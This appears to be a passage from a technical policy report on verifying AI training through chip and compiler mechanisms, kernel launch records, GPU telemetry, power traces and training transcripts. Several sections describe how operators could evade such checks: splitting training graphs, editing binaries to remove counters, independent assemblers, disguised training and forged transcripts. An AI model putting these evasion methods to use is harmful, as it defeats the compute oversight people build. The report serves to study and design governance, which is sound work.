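Many programs can produce PTX, but most of them leave the last step, turning PTX into machine code, to NVIDIA's closed-source tool ptxas or the equivalent in its driver. Triton's open-source compiler generates PTX, according to NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*. Modular, whose Mojo language competes with CUDA, bundles NVIDIA's PTX compiler with its product. Zaneham's independent open-source compiler, *Booth*, produces machine code for AMD GPUs but only PTX for NVIDIA's. NVIDIA publishes a specification for PTX but not for the machine code, according to *An SMT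 Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025).

Developers can now compile GPU code through a second intermediate language besides PTX. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) presents Tile IR, an open-source language for operations on blocks of data. A rule in the PTX compiler would need a counterpart for Tile IR.

XLA is the compiler for Google's accelerators, which are called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). In *From JAX to VLIW*, Toulme rented a TPU for under a dollar and traced how XLA compiled a small program written in JAX, Google's Python framework. The program multiplied two matrices, rescaled the result in two ways and multiplied it by a third matrix. XLA first turned the program into a graph of about 25 operations in a language called HLO, then merged them into five kernels over 71 optimisation passes. It then translated the kernels into a lower-level language, LLO,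 and finally into about 250 bundles of machine instructions.

Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* lists XLA as an open-source compiler for TPUs, CPUs and GPUs. For TPUs, only the first part of the compilation chain is open source. In the GitHub discussion *How to build for TPU*, a developer asked how to compile the TPU part and was told that it is not open source and comes as a prebuilt library.

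Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two compilers for its Trainium chips. According to AWS's *About the NKI Compiler*, the Graph Compiler translates the whole model, while the NKI Compiler translates hand-written kernels one at a time. The Graph Compiler inserts the finished kernels very late in compilation. AWS (2025) announced an open-source NKI Compiler as a private beta and now describes it as open source on its product page. Neither compiler appears in AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution*, although that list covers only repositories that accept outside contributions.

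| Accelerator | Route to machine code | Open source in 2026 | Closed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | CUDA, Triton or other source code, then PTX or Tile IR | Several compilers that produce PTX; the Tile IR language | The PTX compiler |
| Google TPU | Model program, then HLO, then LLO | HLO and many of its optimisations | The TPU code generator |
| AWS Trainium | Model program, then a graph, with NKI kernels inserted late | The PyTorch extension and kernel library; the NKI Compiler, according to AWS | The Graph Compiler, as far as outsiders can tell |

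### Whole graphs and single kernels

XLA and the Graph Compiler can receive an entire model, while the PTX compiler receives kernels without the program that connects them, so the rules each could apply would be very different.

Toulme's graph gives the size and number format of every matrix. Its first multiplication, for example, combines a 16 × 64 matrix with a 64 × 64 one. For a training step, developers usually compile the model, its gradients and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) together. The resulting graph takes in the old weights and returns new ones, which is a strong sign of training.

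| Information | Whole-graph compiler | Single-kernel compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Yes | Yes |
| Sizes of the layers | Yes | Often not, because they arrive at launch |
| Gradients and optimiser | Yes, if the user compiles the training step as one graph | Only as separate pieces of arithmetic |
| How the model is divided among chips | Usually | No |
| Number of training steps | Usually not, because the host program repeats the step | No |
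| Content of the training data | No | No |

Some of the information in a graph is easy to falsify. Toulme's graph labels one group of operations "softmax" and gives the file and line of the source code, but the label comes from the name he gave a Python function, and he could have chosen any name. The operations and sizes are more trustworthy because the compiler generates the machine code from them.

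A single-kernel compiler may miss the most important kernels. TensorFlow, another framework, normally runs each operation with a precompiled GPU kernel, according to OpenXLA. Someone who trains a model this way may compile hardly any GPU code, so the compiler log on their machine would be almost empty.

Whole-graph compilers don't always receive the whole model either. In October 2026, AWS released a public beta of PyTorch support for Trainium with two modes (AWS 2026). One compiles larger parts of the model together. The other, "eager" mode, runs operations as the program reaches them, so no compiler receives the full graph. AWS recommends eager mode for research and debugging, which a rule would have to allow. A developer could also write most of a model as NKI kernels, and the Graph Compiler would then receive mostly references to finished code.

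### What a compiler could do and what the chip would have to check

The simplest measure is for the compiler to sign its output. As with Triton's kernels, the private key must not be on a machine that the user controls, so the vendor would have to compile the code on its own servers or run the compiler in an attested virtual machine that protects the key. The signature must also cover the final machine code, not just the PTX, because the chip receives only the machine code.

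The chip's loader would have to refuse binaries without this signature, as with any other signed kernel. Even then, the signature shows only which compiler produced the code. It is useful mainly for enforcing other rules, because the vendor can make the compiler sign only code that complies with them.

A compiler could also log the computation graph. Toulme used a few settings to make Google's compiler save the graph after each optimisation pass. For an inspector to rely on the log, each entry would have to contain a hash of the graph and a hash of the resulting binary, signed together. The chip would also have to report the hash of every binary it loaded. Otherwise, a developer could compile a weather model for the log and run a training program compiled elsewhere.

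Refusing certain graphs is harder. Suppose the rule forbids any graph that updates the weights of a model above a certain size. The chip still has to reject unsigned code, but a developer could split the training step into separate graphs that compute the model's output, the gradients and the new weights. Each graph could look like permitted arithmetic, and all of the binaries would have valid signatures. To detect this, the compiler would need to compare everything the developer had submitted, and the chip might need to restrict which binaries can run one after another.

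Counters would avoid some of this difficulty, because they add up the work however the developer divides it. The two matrix multiplications in Toulme's program take

2 × 16 × 64 × 64 + 2 × 16 × 64 × 32 = 196,608

operations per run, counting each multiplication and each addition. The sizes are fixed, so the compiler could calculate this number in advance and insert an instruction that adds it to a running total whenever the program runs. If a loop's length depends on the data, as AWS's kernel language allows, the compiler would have to put the instruction inside the loop.

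The chip would need to store the total where no other code could reset it, include it in a signed report and refuse binaries without counters. A chip that did this might as well count the arithmetic in hardware, which would work for code from any compiler. The compiler could then add information that the hardware cannot easily determine, such as whether the operations were part of a training step.

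### Getting around the compiler

None of these measures restricts a determined user of today's NVIDIA GPUs, which accept machine code from any source. The easiest way around a new rule would be to keep an old copy of the compiler. Petrie and Aarne note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that owners can easily replace software but not signed firmware.

Users can also write machine code without the vendor's compiler. Ivanov and colleagues built their own A100 machine code generator for SAGE. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) describes extending CuAssembler, an open-source assembler, from Ampere to Hopper in order to control every instruction in its tests.

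The strongest evidence comes from *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026), which presents an open-source assembler for SASS, NVIDIA's name for its machine code. The assembler also covers Blackwell and Rubin. NVIDIA supplies a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable text, but no public tool that does the reverse for recent data-centre GPUs. Gai ran the disassembler on existing binaries to obtain about 213 million pairs, each containing a readable instruction and its 128 bits of machine code.

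Gai's program learns the encoding with XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. A simplified example in the paper has four-bit inputs and eight-bit outputs, including these:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 10011111 |
| 1000 | 10100101 |
| 1010 | 01100110 |

Combining the three inputs with XOR gives a new input, 1110, and combining their outputs with XOR gives its encoding, 01011100. The program cannot construct 1001 because every input it has learned from ends in 0, so it reports the instruction as unsupported instead of guessing.

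The assembler rebuilt all 3,225 binaries in the main test, and all 3.41 billion bytes of executable code matched the originals. It had learned from those same binaries, so a test on unfamiliar software better shows how it handles new code. On binaries from two other libraries for Rubin, it could at first encode 81.5% and 85.4% of the instructions. After learning from 24 of those binaries, it could encode the rest.

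Writing a fast program from scratch is still difficult. NVIDIA's instructions contain timing settings that determine when the next instruction may start, and Gai's assembler encodes these settings but does not choose them. Someone evading a rule could avoid most of this work by compiling a program normally and then editing the binary, for example by replacing the instruction that updates a counter with one that does nothing.

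Developers also edit machine code for legitimate reasons. *CuAsmRL* (2025) describes a program that reorders the instructions in compiled kernels to make them faster. Gai cites an average improvement of 9% on a set of language-model kernels, and 26% in the best case. A chip that accepted only the compiler's original output would reject these faster kernels.

Open-source graphics drivers offer another way to avoid the vendor's compiler. Ekstrand (2025) announced in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* that NVK, an open-source driver with its own compiler, supported NVIDIA's desktop Blackwell cards. Hopper support was mostly in place but untested, because few of the developers had access to the hardware. NVK implements the Vulkan interface, so it cannot simply replace CUDA for a large training run.

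Vendors can make loading software reject older compiled code. AWS says a future version of its runtime will reject models that contain certain data-transfer instructions, and tells users to recompile them. Its reason appears to be technical, but a vendor could use a similar check to reject code from compilers that lacked a required counter. The check would have to be in a part of the system that the user cannot replace.

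### Microsoft's shader hash

Microsoft has already tried a compiler-issued mark, though only to catch errors. Its DirectX software runs small graphics programs, called shaders, in an intermediate format. *Open Sourcing DXIL Validator Hash* (Bieneman, 2024) describes how a validator checks each compiled shader and, if it passes, writes a hash into the file. DirectX recomputes the hash before accepting the shader.

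Developers could build Microsoft's open-source compiler themselves, for example to fix a bug without waiting for the next release. But according to Microsoft's *Using the GitHub dxcompiler.dll*, a compiler built this way validates shaders without signing them by default, and unsigned shaders fail on ordinary users' computers. Some developers reverse-engineered the hash algorithm used for signing because they needed to bypass the check in debugging tools, experimental features and software that translates between graphics systems.

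Microsoft eventually gave them an official way to skip the hash check. Its *Agility SDK 1.716.0-preview & 1.615-retail* (2025) introduced a "BYPASS" value that an application can put in place of the hash. DirectX then passes the shader to the driver unchecked.

Bieneman writes that the hash was never a security feature. It used no private key, so anyone who knew the algorithm could compute it. A digital signature would prevent such forgery, but developers would still need to test new compilers and unusual code. A vendor that enforced signatures on AI chips would probably face similar pressure for exceptions, and it would have to ensure that the people the rule was meant to restrict couldn't use any of them.

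### Bugs, secrets and competition

If the vendor's compiler were compulsory, its bugs would be harder to avoid, because developers could no longer switch to another compiler or patch a private copy. A laboratory halfway through a training run might also reasonably refuse an update that could change its results. In October 2026, for example, AWS changed the default number format of one matrix multiplication kernel and warned that results would differ without any error message.

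The chip could accept several compiler versions and reject one only when someone found a serious fault in it. Petrie and Aarne describe a stricter mechanism for firmware, rollback protection, in which the device stores a minimum version number and refuses anything older. Applied to compilers, this would stop people from using old copies, but it would also force honest users to recompile. Some compiler bugs could defeat the rule by letting a user write a graph that looked harmless but compiled into something else. Checking the finished binary, as Honeycomb does for memory safety, would reduce reliance on a perfect compiler.

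Confidentiality is a more serious objection. If the vendor compiled code on its own servers, it would receive the developer's layer sizes and optimiser, and perhaps how the developer divides a model among thousands of chips. These are valuable secrets, and the vendor may be a competitor. Toulme's graph also included a file path containing his username.

A developer could keep the graph private by running the compiler in an attested virtual machine at its own site. The compiler would check the graph against the rule and release only a signature and a hash. Petrie and Aarne likewise favour automated checks that do not require developers to show model details to auditors. The developer would still have to trust that the compiler did not leak anything. This is easier to establish if outsiders can inspect the compiler's source code, but much of the code they would need is currently closed.

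Compiler signatures could also increase the vendor's market power. Triton, Mojo and Booth produce PTX, so they could still compete at the level above if NVIDIA's GPUs accepted only code from NVIDIA's PTX compiler. But NVIDIA could refuse to compile a rival's code or charge for compiling it, and code from independent assemblers would no longer run. A regulator could require the chip to accept several approved compilers, including open-source ones. Each added compiler would give users more choice but also give attackers another compiler to search for faults.

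### Rented chips and chips sold to customers

Google and AWS mostly rent out their accelerators, so they control the machines as well as the compilers. They could check signatures in software beneath the customer's virtual machine, where the customer cannot remove the check. Code would have to be loaded through that software, but the chip might not need to change. NVIDIA sells GPUs to companies that install them in their own data centres. For those chips, the check has to be in firmware, in hardware or in an attested virtual machine that the owner cannot bypass.

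Petrie and Aarne suggest that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how customers use accelerators under domestic regulation. They doubt that this would work for international agreements, because there may be no organisation that every country would trust with such detailed information.

Controls on rented accelerators also do not cover the provider's own work. Google trains its models on TPUs and can change both the compiler and the software that checks signatures. A rule enforced through these tools could restrict Google's customers, but an inspector seeking evidence about Google would need a check that Google could not alter alone.

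## Reading a list of kernels for what it says about the model

A verifier with a complete and trustworthy record of every kernel that a cluster launched, in order and with the size of each job, could tell roughly how large a model is and how much computation went into it, but very little about what the model learned. No existing load log or compiler log provides such a record.

### One training step as a list of kernels

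A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists mostly of transformer layers with the same structure. In each layer, attention combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at every position. The backward pass calculates gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction error. The optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

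*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) recorded the kernels that eight AMD MI300X GPUs ran while training Llama 3 8B, a model with 32 layers. The table below follows the paper's list of operations but simplifies the layer. In the simplified layer, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers (the layer's width), which the feed-forward network expands to 16,384 (the inner width) and then shrinks back. Llama 3 8B itself has an inner width of 14,336 and one more feed-forward matrix. The table's figures are for one GPU processing a single text of 8,192 tokens.

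| Kernels, in order of launch | Operations (trillions) | Also used in inference? |
|---|---|---|
| All-gather: collect the layer's weights from the other GPUs | None | In some multi-GPU set-ups |
| Normalisation: rescale each token's numbers | Under 0.01 | Yes |
| Three matrix multiplications that prepare the inputs to attention | 0.82 | Yes |
| Attention | 0.55 | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication on the output of attention | 0.27 | Yes |
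| Addition and a second normalisation | Under 0.01 | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication from width 4,096 to 16,384, then a simple function of each number | 1.10 | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication from 16,384 back to 4,096, then an addition | 1.10 | Yes |
| Backward pass: collect the weights again and compute gradients in reverse order | About 7.7 | No, but it can use the same matrix multiplication kernels |
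| Reduce-scatter: add up the gradients from all GPUs and give each GPU a share | Under 0.01 | Not for gradients |
| Optimiser update | Under 0.01 | No |

In the full model, the forward kernels run for all 32 layers before the backward pass starts at the last layer.

The figure of 1.10 trillion comes from multiplying an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 16,384 one. The result has 8,192 × 16,384 entries, and each is a sum of 4,096 products. Counting every multiplication and every addition gives

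2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 16,384 ≈ 1.1 trillion operations.

The backward pass needs two more multiplications for the same weights, one to compute the gradient of the layer's input and one to compute the gradient of the weights. Both involve the same three dimensions in a different arrangement, so each takes 1.1 trillion operations, or 2.2 trillion together.

Real lists are much longer. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on further training of DeepSeek-V4 models with Huawei's Ascend chips, reports a trace with 206,503 compute kernel launches, which took 39.84 seconds in total, averaging about 0.2 milliseconds each. Some operations shown as one step in a diagram ran as several small kernels.

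The same model can also produce different lists, because training software such as the system in *ForgeTrain* (2026) may pick the fastest of several kernels for each matrix size. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing a normalisation kernel that occupied so many of the GPU's compute units that it delayed communication. The new kernel shortened each step by 10%, and the model's design stayed the same. The verifier therefore has to know what the kernel behind each hash does ("normalisation, any version") before it can compare two lists.

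### Estimating training compute from launches

To estimate the amount of computation, the verifier needs the launch settings as well as a load log. If each block of threads computes a tile of 128 × 256 results, the 1.1-trillion-operation multiplication needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 blocks. The verifier can work out the size of the output from the number of blocks, but it has to get the length of the sums from the kernel's arguments. Some kernels use a fixed number of blocks for any matrix, so the verifier can get the size only from the arguments.

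The verifier can then calculate the operations in each launch and add them up. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the total to expect in the forward pass, per token:

2*L*(4*d*² + 2*df* + *sd*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width, *f* the inner width and *s* the length of the text. The first two terms in the brackets add up to the number of weights in a layer, which is 201 million in the example. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The last term is for attention and grows with *s*.

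*GeoTrain* (2026) likewise uses two operations per weight for the forward pass and about twice as many for the backward pass. Together these give a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 32 of the example layers has 6.44 billion parameters, not counting the parts that handle the vocabulary. The rule gives 317 trillion operations for a step with 8,192 tokens. The launches add up to more, about 369 trillion, because they include attention, which the rule leaves out. If 1,024 GPUs each ran this step 100,000 times, they would process 839 billion tokens and perform 3.2 × 10²² operations by the rule, or 3.8 × 10²² by adding up the launches. Both totals are far below the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in the revoked US order, but a difference of this size could matter for a run close to a threshold.

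Other differences come from how developers run the model. To save memory, many discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a legal threshold has to state whether repeated work counts. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so the rule should count only those weights. The sizes of their multiplications may also be in GPU memory instead of the launch arguments. If so, the verifier would need to record them separately.

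The total number of operations alone does not distinguish training from inference. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and inference about two, so running a model on three trillion tokens takes about as much computation as training it on one trillion.

A power meter outside the chip is harder for an operator to falsify than a software log, but it gives a much less precise total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much hidden work a power reading could not rule out. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the matrices and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. From measurements on A100 GPUs, they calculated that in the worst case the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, which is possible because the hidden work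 may use a faster format. The figure fell to 0.059 in the most restricted case, where the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions.

### Reading off the model's size and design

The launch record also shows the model's dimensions. The number of attention kernels in a forward pass usually gives the number of layers, and the matrix sizes give the widths. The verifier can estimate the number of parameters from these, then use the rule of six to get the number of training tokens.

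Attackers have used similar information to steal trade secrets. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) shows how to infer a network's layers from the duration and memory traffic of successive kernels. *InferNet* (2023) describes how to identify a network's design from totals of kernel calls alone. A developer might therefore consider even a list of hashes and launch sizes confidential.

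*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to oversight. Its software reads hardware counters while matrix multiplication kernels run, then checks whether the readings fit a claimed minimum or maximum model size. The published code (sept-usc's *Wave*) includes tests with claims set at 0.75 and 1.25 times the real size, and an attack on the maximum-size check in which the operator splits large layers into smaller multiplications.

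Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that reading these counters adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, because Wave relies on a tool for debugging kernels. A launch record should add much less, since the driver already handles the sizes.

### Different models with the same list

Three training runs that use the 32-layer model from the example can launch the same kernels, in the same order and with the same sizes, even if one produces a chatbot, another a model of proteins, and the third a model trained on instructions for making weapons. The runs' data, objective, starting weights and purpose can all differ without changing the list.

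A list of kernels reveals little about the training data, because the host computer converts text into numbers and the kernels do the same arithmetic whatever the numbers represent. The protein model might be recognisable from its final multiplication, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. For 8,192 positions, this takes 8.6 trillion operations with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, but only 2.1 billion with a vocabulary of 32, and proteins need only a few dozen symbols. The developer could hide this difference by choosing a larger vocabulary than necessary or writing the proteins out as ordinary text. The chatbot and the weapons model both learn from ordinary text, so vocabulary size would not distinguish them.

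Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because the data determines which experts process each token. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts. A launch record would probably reveal less, since it would show at most how many of the 8,192 tokens went to each expert.

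**Objective.** A developer can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to comply with them using the same kernels, because only the target answers differ. Some changes in training method do show up in the order of kernel launches. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates answers and trains on them after they are scored, so the record would show inference between weight updates, but not which answers scored well.

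**Starting weights.** Training from random weights and continuing to train an existing model use the same kernels, which is a problem for compute thresholds. If a developer obtains a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train elsewhere and adds 10²² operations of its own, its launch record shows only the 10²². A hash of the starting weights would help if the verifier recognised it.

A laboratory could train a model on virus genomes to design either vaccines or weapons. Every number in the two runs could be identical, so no measurement of the chips could reveal which purpose the laboratory had. The verifier would have to rely on documents, interviews and checks on who gets to use the finished model.

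O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware could help developers report facts such as the quantity of compute, the training techniques and the data. A launch record is good evidence for the quantity of compute and some evidence for the techniques, but it is nearly useless for the data.

### Approved kernels in unapproved combinations

A regulator's allowlist might contain only the kernels needed for inference, including general ones for multiplying matrices and for adding and multiplying individual numbers. A developer could still train a model with those kernels. The matrix multiplication kernels can do most of the backward pass, and the simplest optimiser multiplies each gradient by a small number and subtracts the result from the weight.

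This would be slower than normal training. Developers usually compute attention with a specialised kernel that avoids moving intermediate results in and out of the GPU's main memory. Kurzynski and colleagues cite a 7.6-fold speed-up of attention from this technique, so the backward pass through attention could be much slower without a specialised kernel. The large matrix multiplications, which took about 60% of the forward and backward time in their tests, would slow down much less.

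The regulator could not leave out matrix multiplication either. Studies cited in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) found that it accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in language models. But its presence reveals very little about the workload. Monfared and colleagues use it without any model, timing a GPU as it multiplies random matrices to find out whether the GPU is busy with other work. Gargiulo and Kulp class matrix multiplication, softmax and normalisation as non-AI work when each runs alone.

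The order of launches is better evidence. *Resource-aware Computation-Communication Overlap for multi-GPU ML Workloads* (2026) points out that in training on many GPUs, matrix multiplication and communication recur in the same sequence at every step. A verifier who found the sequence in the table repeated thousands of times, including the reduce-scatter and the optimiser update, could be fairly confident that the cluster was training a model. Failing to find it would be much weaker evidence that the cluster was not training, because training on one GPU needs no communication and a developer can rearrange the steps.

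As in a compiler's graph, the most direct sign of training is an update to the weights. Launch arguments include memory addresses, so software could in principle trace which kernels write to the memory holding the weights. It would also have to follow copies of the weights and allow for changes not caused by training, such as loading a different model. None of the 2026 classifiers described below does this.

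### Telling training from inference without a list

Today's GPUs do not produce a trustworthy launch record, so researchers have tried to detect AI training from coarser signals. Early results came from cooperative users. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a classifier that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but notes that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion. Several studies from 2026 include such tests.

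#### Telemetry from the GPU

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training from readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide. They sampled nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as physics simulation and video processing.

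The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not learned from. It found 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. At that rate, an inspector who took one reading from each of 1,000 GPUs running only inference would get about 31 false alarms. The inspector could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold but would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier. They tried 20 families of disguise, which included slowing training down, mixing it with other work and imitating other programs. To simulate a new disguise, they left one family out of the classifier's examples and tested the classifier on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises by an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Accuracy on those disguises alone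 ranged from 43% to 87%. Training across several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, which gives the inspector some advantage because the operator can spread out the extra energy use but cannot avoid it. However, the inspector receives the readings through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent the operator from forging them.

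#### Power traces from an H200

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this assumption in September 2026 by measuring from outside the GPU. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million samples per second. The traces covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in training and inference, and 25 non-AI workloads.

Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have given 55%. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect its speed to depend more on memory than on arithmetic, which would explain why the GPU draws less power during it. Accuracy was still about 95% when the probe took only 38,000 samples per second.

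They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference by four methods. They tested the classifier on each method after giving it examples of the other three, and it caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the methods. The fourth method mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and so needs only a very short update. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of these traces. Adding a rule that detected the brief dip in power during the update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. In the four models with reported slowdowns, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

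The inference traces only recorded models processing input text. This is an important limitation because a chatbot also generates its answer one token at a time, which loads the GPU quite differently.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the two published versions of this classifier in November on another set of H200 recordings, with a much smaller model (168 million parameters). The version that had learned from disguised training caught all three runs with training hidden beside inference, but it also flagged as training every recording of the model reading prompts. The other version flagged only 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed one of the hidden runs. The sampling rate and filtering also differed between the two studies, so the cause of these errors is uncertain. Even so, a high score on one set of workloads does not guarantee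 a similar score on another.

Kimpson's own method compares the electrical current with recordings of the operator's declared work. It flagged genuine training, but also a run that computed every update and then discarded it, leaving the model unchanged. An alarm therefore shows unusual activity but not that anyone has produced a new model.

#### Power for a whole data centre

A meter on the supply to a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. In simulations, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

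The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. However, all the power traces were simulated. The method also detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it too.

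### Which questions a kernel record can answer

The table assumes that the record is complete and that the verifier knows what each kernel does.

| Question | Kernel identities | Launch sizes and order |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chips run AI work? | Often, from specialised kernels such as attention | Yes, in most cases |
| How large is the model? | No | Yes, approximately |
| How much computation took place? | No | Yes |
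| Was it training or inference? | Backward and optimiser kernels suggest training; their absence proves little | Usually, but a developer can disguise the order |
| Which training method did the developer use? | Occasionally | Partly |
| What data did the model learn from? | No | No, apart from hints such as vocabulary size |
| Did training start from an existing model? | No | No |
| What is the model for? | No | No |

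More detailed kernel logs would not help much with the last three questions. The data and starting weights are inputs to the kernels, so the verifier needs evidence about them, such as hashes that the developer commits to and someone can check by rerunning part of the run. The model's purpose depends on what people intend to do with it.

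## Checking a declared training run against what the chips did

A verifier can also let a developer run any kernels without approving them first, ask the developer to declare the resulting training run, and then test the declaration. The declaration can include the data and the starting weights, which a list of kernels leaves out. JIT compilation causes no difficulty, because nobody has to review a kernel before it runs. But the verifier needs a way to detect a false declaration and some evidence that the chips did no undeclared work.

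### Training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a *training transcript* of each run. It contains the settings (including the random seed), the training data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. To connect a transcript to particular chips, the scheme adds a record that the chips' own firmware keeps:

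1. At the start of a run, the developer commits to the settings and data by giving the firmware a hash of them.
2. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the host's storage. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only a part of the weights, called a shard.
3. The firmware hashes the shard and stores the hash where only firmware can write.
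4. Later, an inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks the developer for the transcript that explains each one.
5. The verifier reruns some segments of the transcript and checks that the declared run leads to the logged shard.

The firmware has to copy the weights at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could put harmless weights in memory just before each copy. It also has to find the weights. Shavit suggests logging the compiled code along with the memory regions that supposedly hold the weights, so that an inspector can compare the code with the developer's source.

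A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so a developer would struggle to find a different, innocent run that produces the same numbers. The commitment in step 1 makes this harder, because the developer makes it before knowing which weights the firmware will log. The commitment works less well for reinforcement learning, because some of the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

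Shavit would also require every run to start from random weights that a public generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise a developer could stay below a compute threshold by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

Developers would refuse to hand over their data and weights, so they would at first give the verifier only hashes. The reruns would take place in a *trusted cluster*, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier would learn only whether the checks passed. The same cluster could also test the data or the finished model, for example by searching the training text for code that exploits security flaws.

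### The chance of catching a false segment

Rerunning a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier has to choose a sample. If a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier reruns *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer invented 100 of them. Rerunning 10 random segments gives a 65% chance of catching at least one invented segment, and rerunning 29 gives 95%. If only one segment is false, 29 reruns have a 2.9% chance of finding it, and the verifier would have to rerun 950 segments to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a largely invented run, but it is likely to miss a single altered segment, which might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

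In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on small networks of up to about 500,000 parameters. Their forger stopped training early and made up the rest of the record. The verifier reran ten segments.

| Share of the run made up | Forged runs that should escape, at most | Forged runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49%, depending on the network |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
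| 50% | 0.1% | None |

In the worst group, 22 of 45 forged runs went undetected, 21 of them because the sample missed the forged part. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect forgeries from statistics the developer reported about each step, without rerunning anything. The forger copied genuine statistics and added a little noise, and none of the three detectors did much better than guessing.

The verifier must not reveal which segments it will check until the developer has committed to the entire run. If it announced them gradually, the developer could fabricate everything after the last one without being caught.

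This forger was unsophisticated. Shavit cites attacks that construct false records that can pass such reruns, as do Nguyen and colleagues, and some of these attacks take less compute than honest training. A developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use even more compute than the original run took. Shavit therefore treats a provably secure check as an open problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests that take less compute, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error or in the size of the weight changes between checkpoints. The verifier can then focus its reruns on suspicious segments.

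### Why honest reruns differ

Rerunning a training segment rarely produces exactly the same weights, even if the segment was declared honestly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs divide long sums among many threads, and the order of addition can vary between GPU models or even between two runs on one GPU. The rounding differences then grow from one training step to the next.

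The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measured each rerun's error as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in their own honest reruns. For image-recognition networks, whose GPU kernels did not reproduce exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a segment could pass even if its declared result was wrong by most of the distance the weights had moved. This explains the remaining escape among the 22. Its sample included a partly genuine segment with an error of 0.58, below its tolerance of 0.65.

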